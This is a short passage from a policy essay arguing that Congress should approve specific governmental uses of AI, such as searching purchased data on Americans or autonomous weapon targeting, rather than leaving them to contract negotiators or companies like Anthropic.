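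The best arguments on both sides support a role for the legislature. Chatham House complains that contract negotiators are now making the most important decisions about military AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a larger role for Congress. The Senate confirms senior officials but not ordinary ones, because a single clerk can do only limited harm. An AI system may eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, and that reason for leaving its deployment to the executive would then no longer hold.

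Senators would be slow, and they could not sensibly vote on a model that changes every few months. They could vote on uses instead, such as searching purchased data about Americans or letting a weapon choose its own targets. That would give the Pentagon a rule it could plan around and give Anthropic less reason to write its own. A founder might still find a use repugnant after Congress had approved it. In that case, the company should be free to decline the work, and the government should be free to buy from another company.
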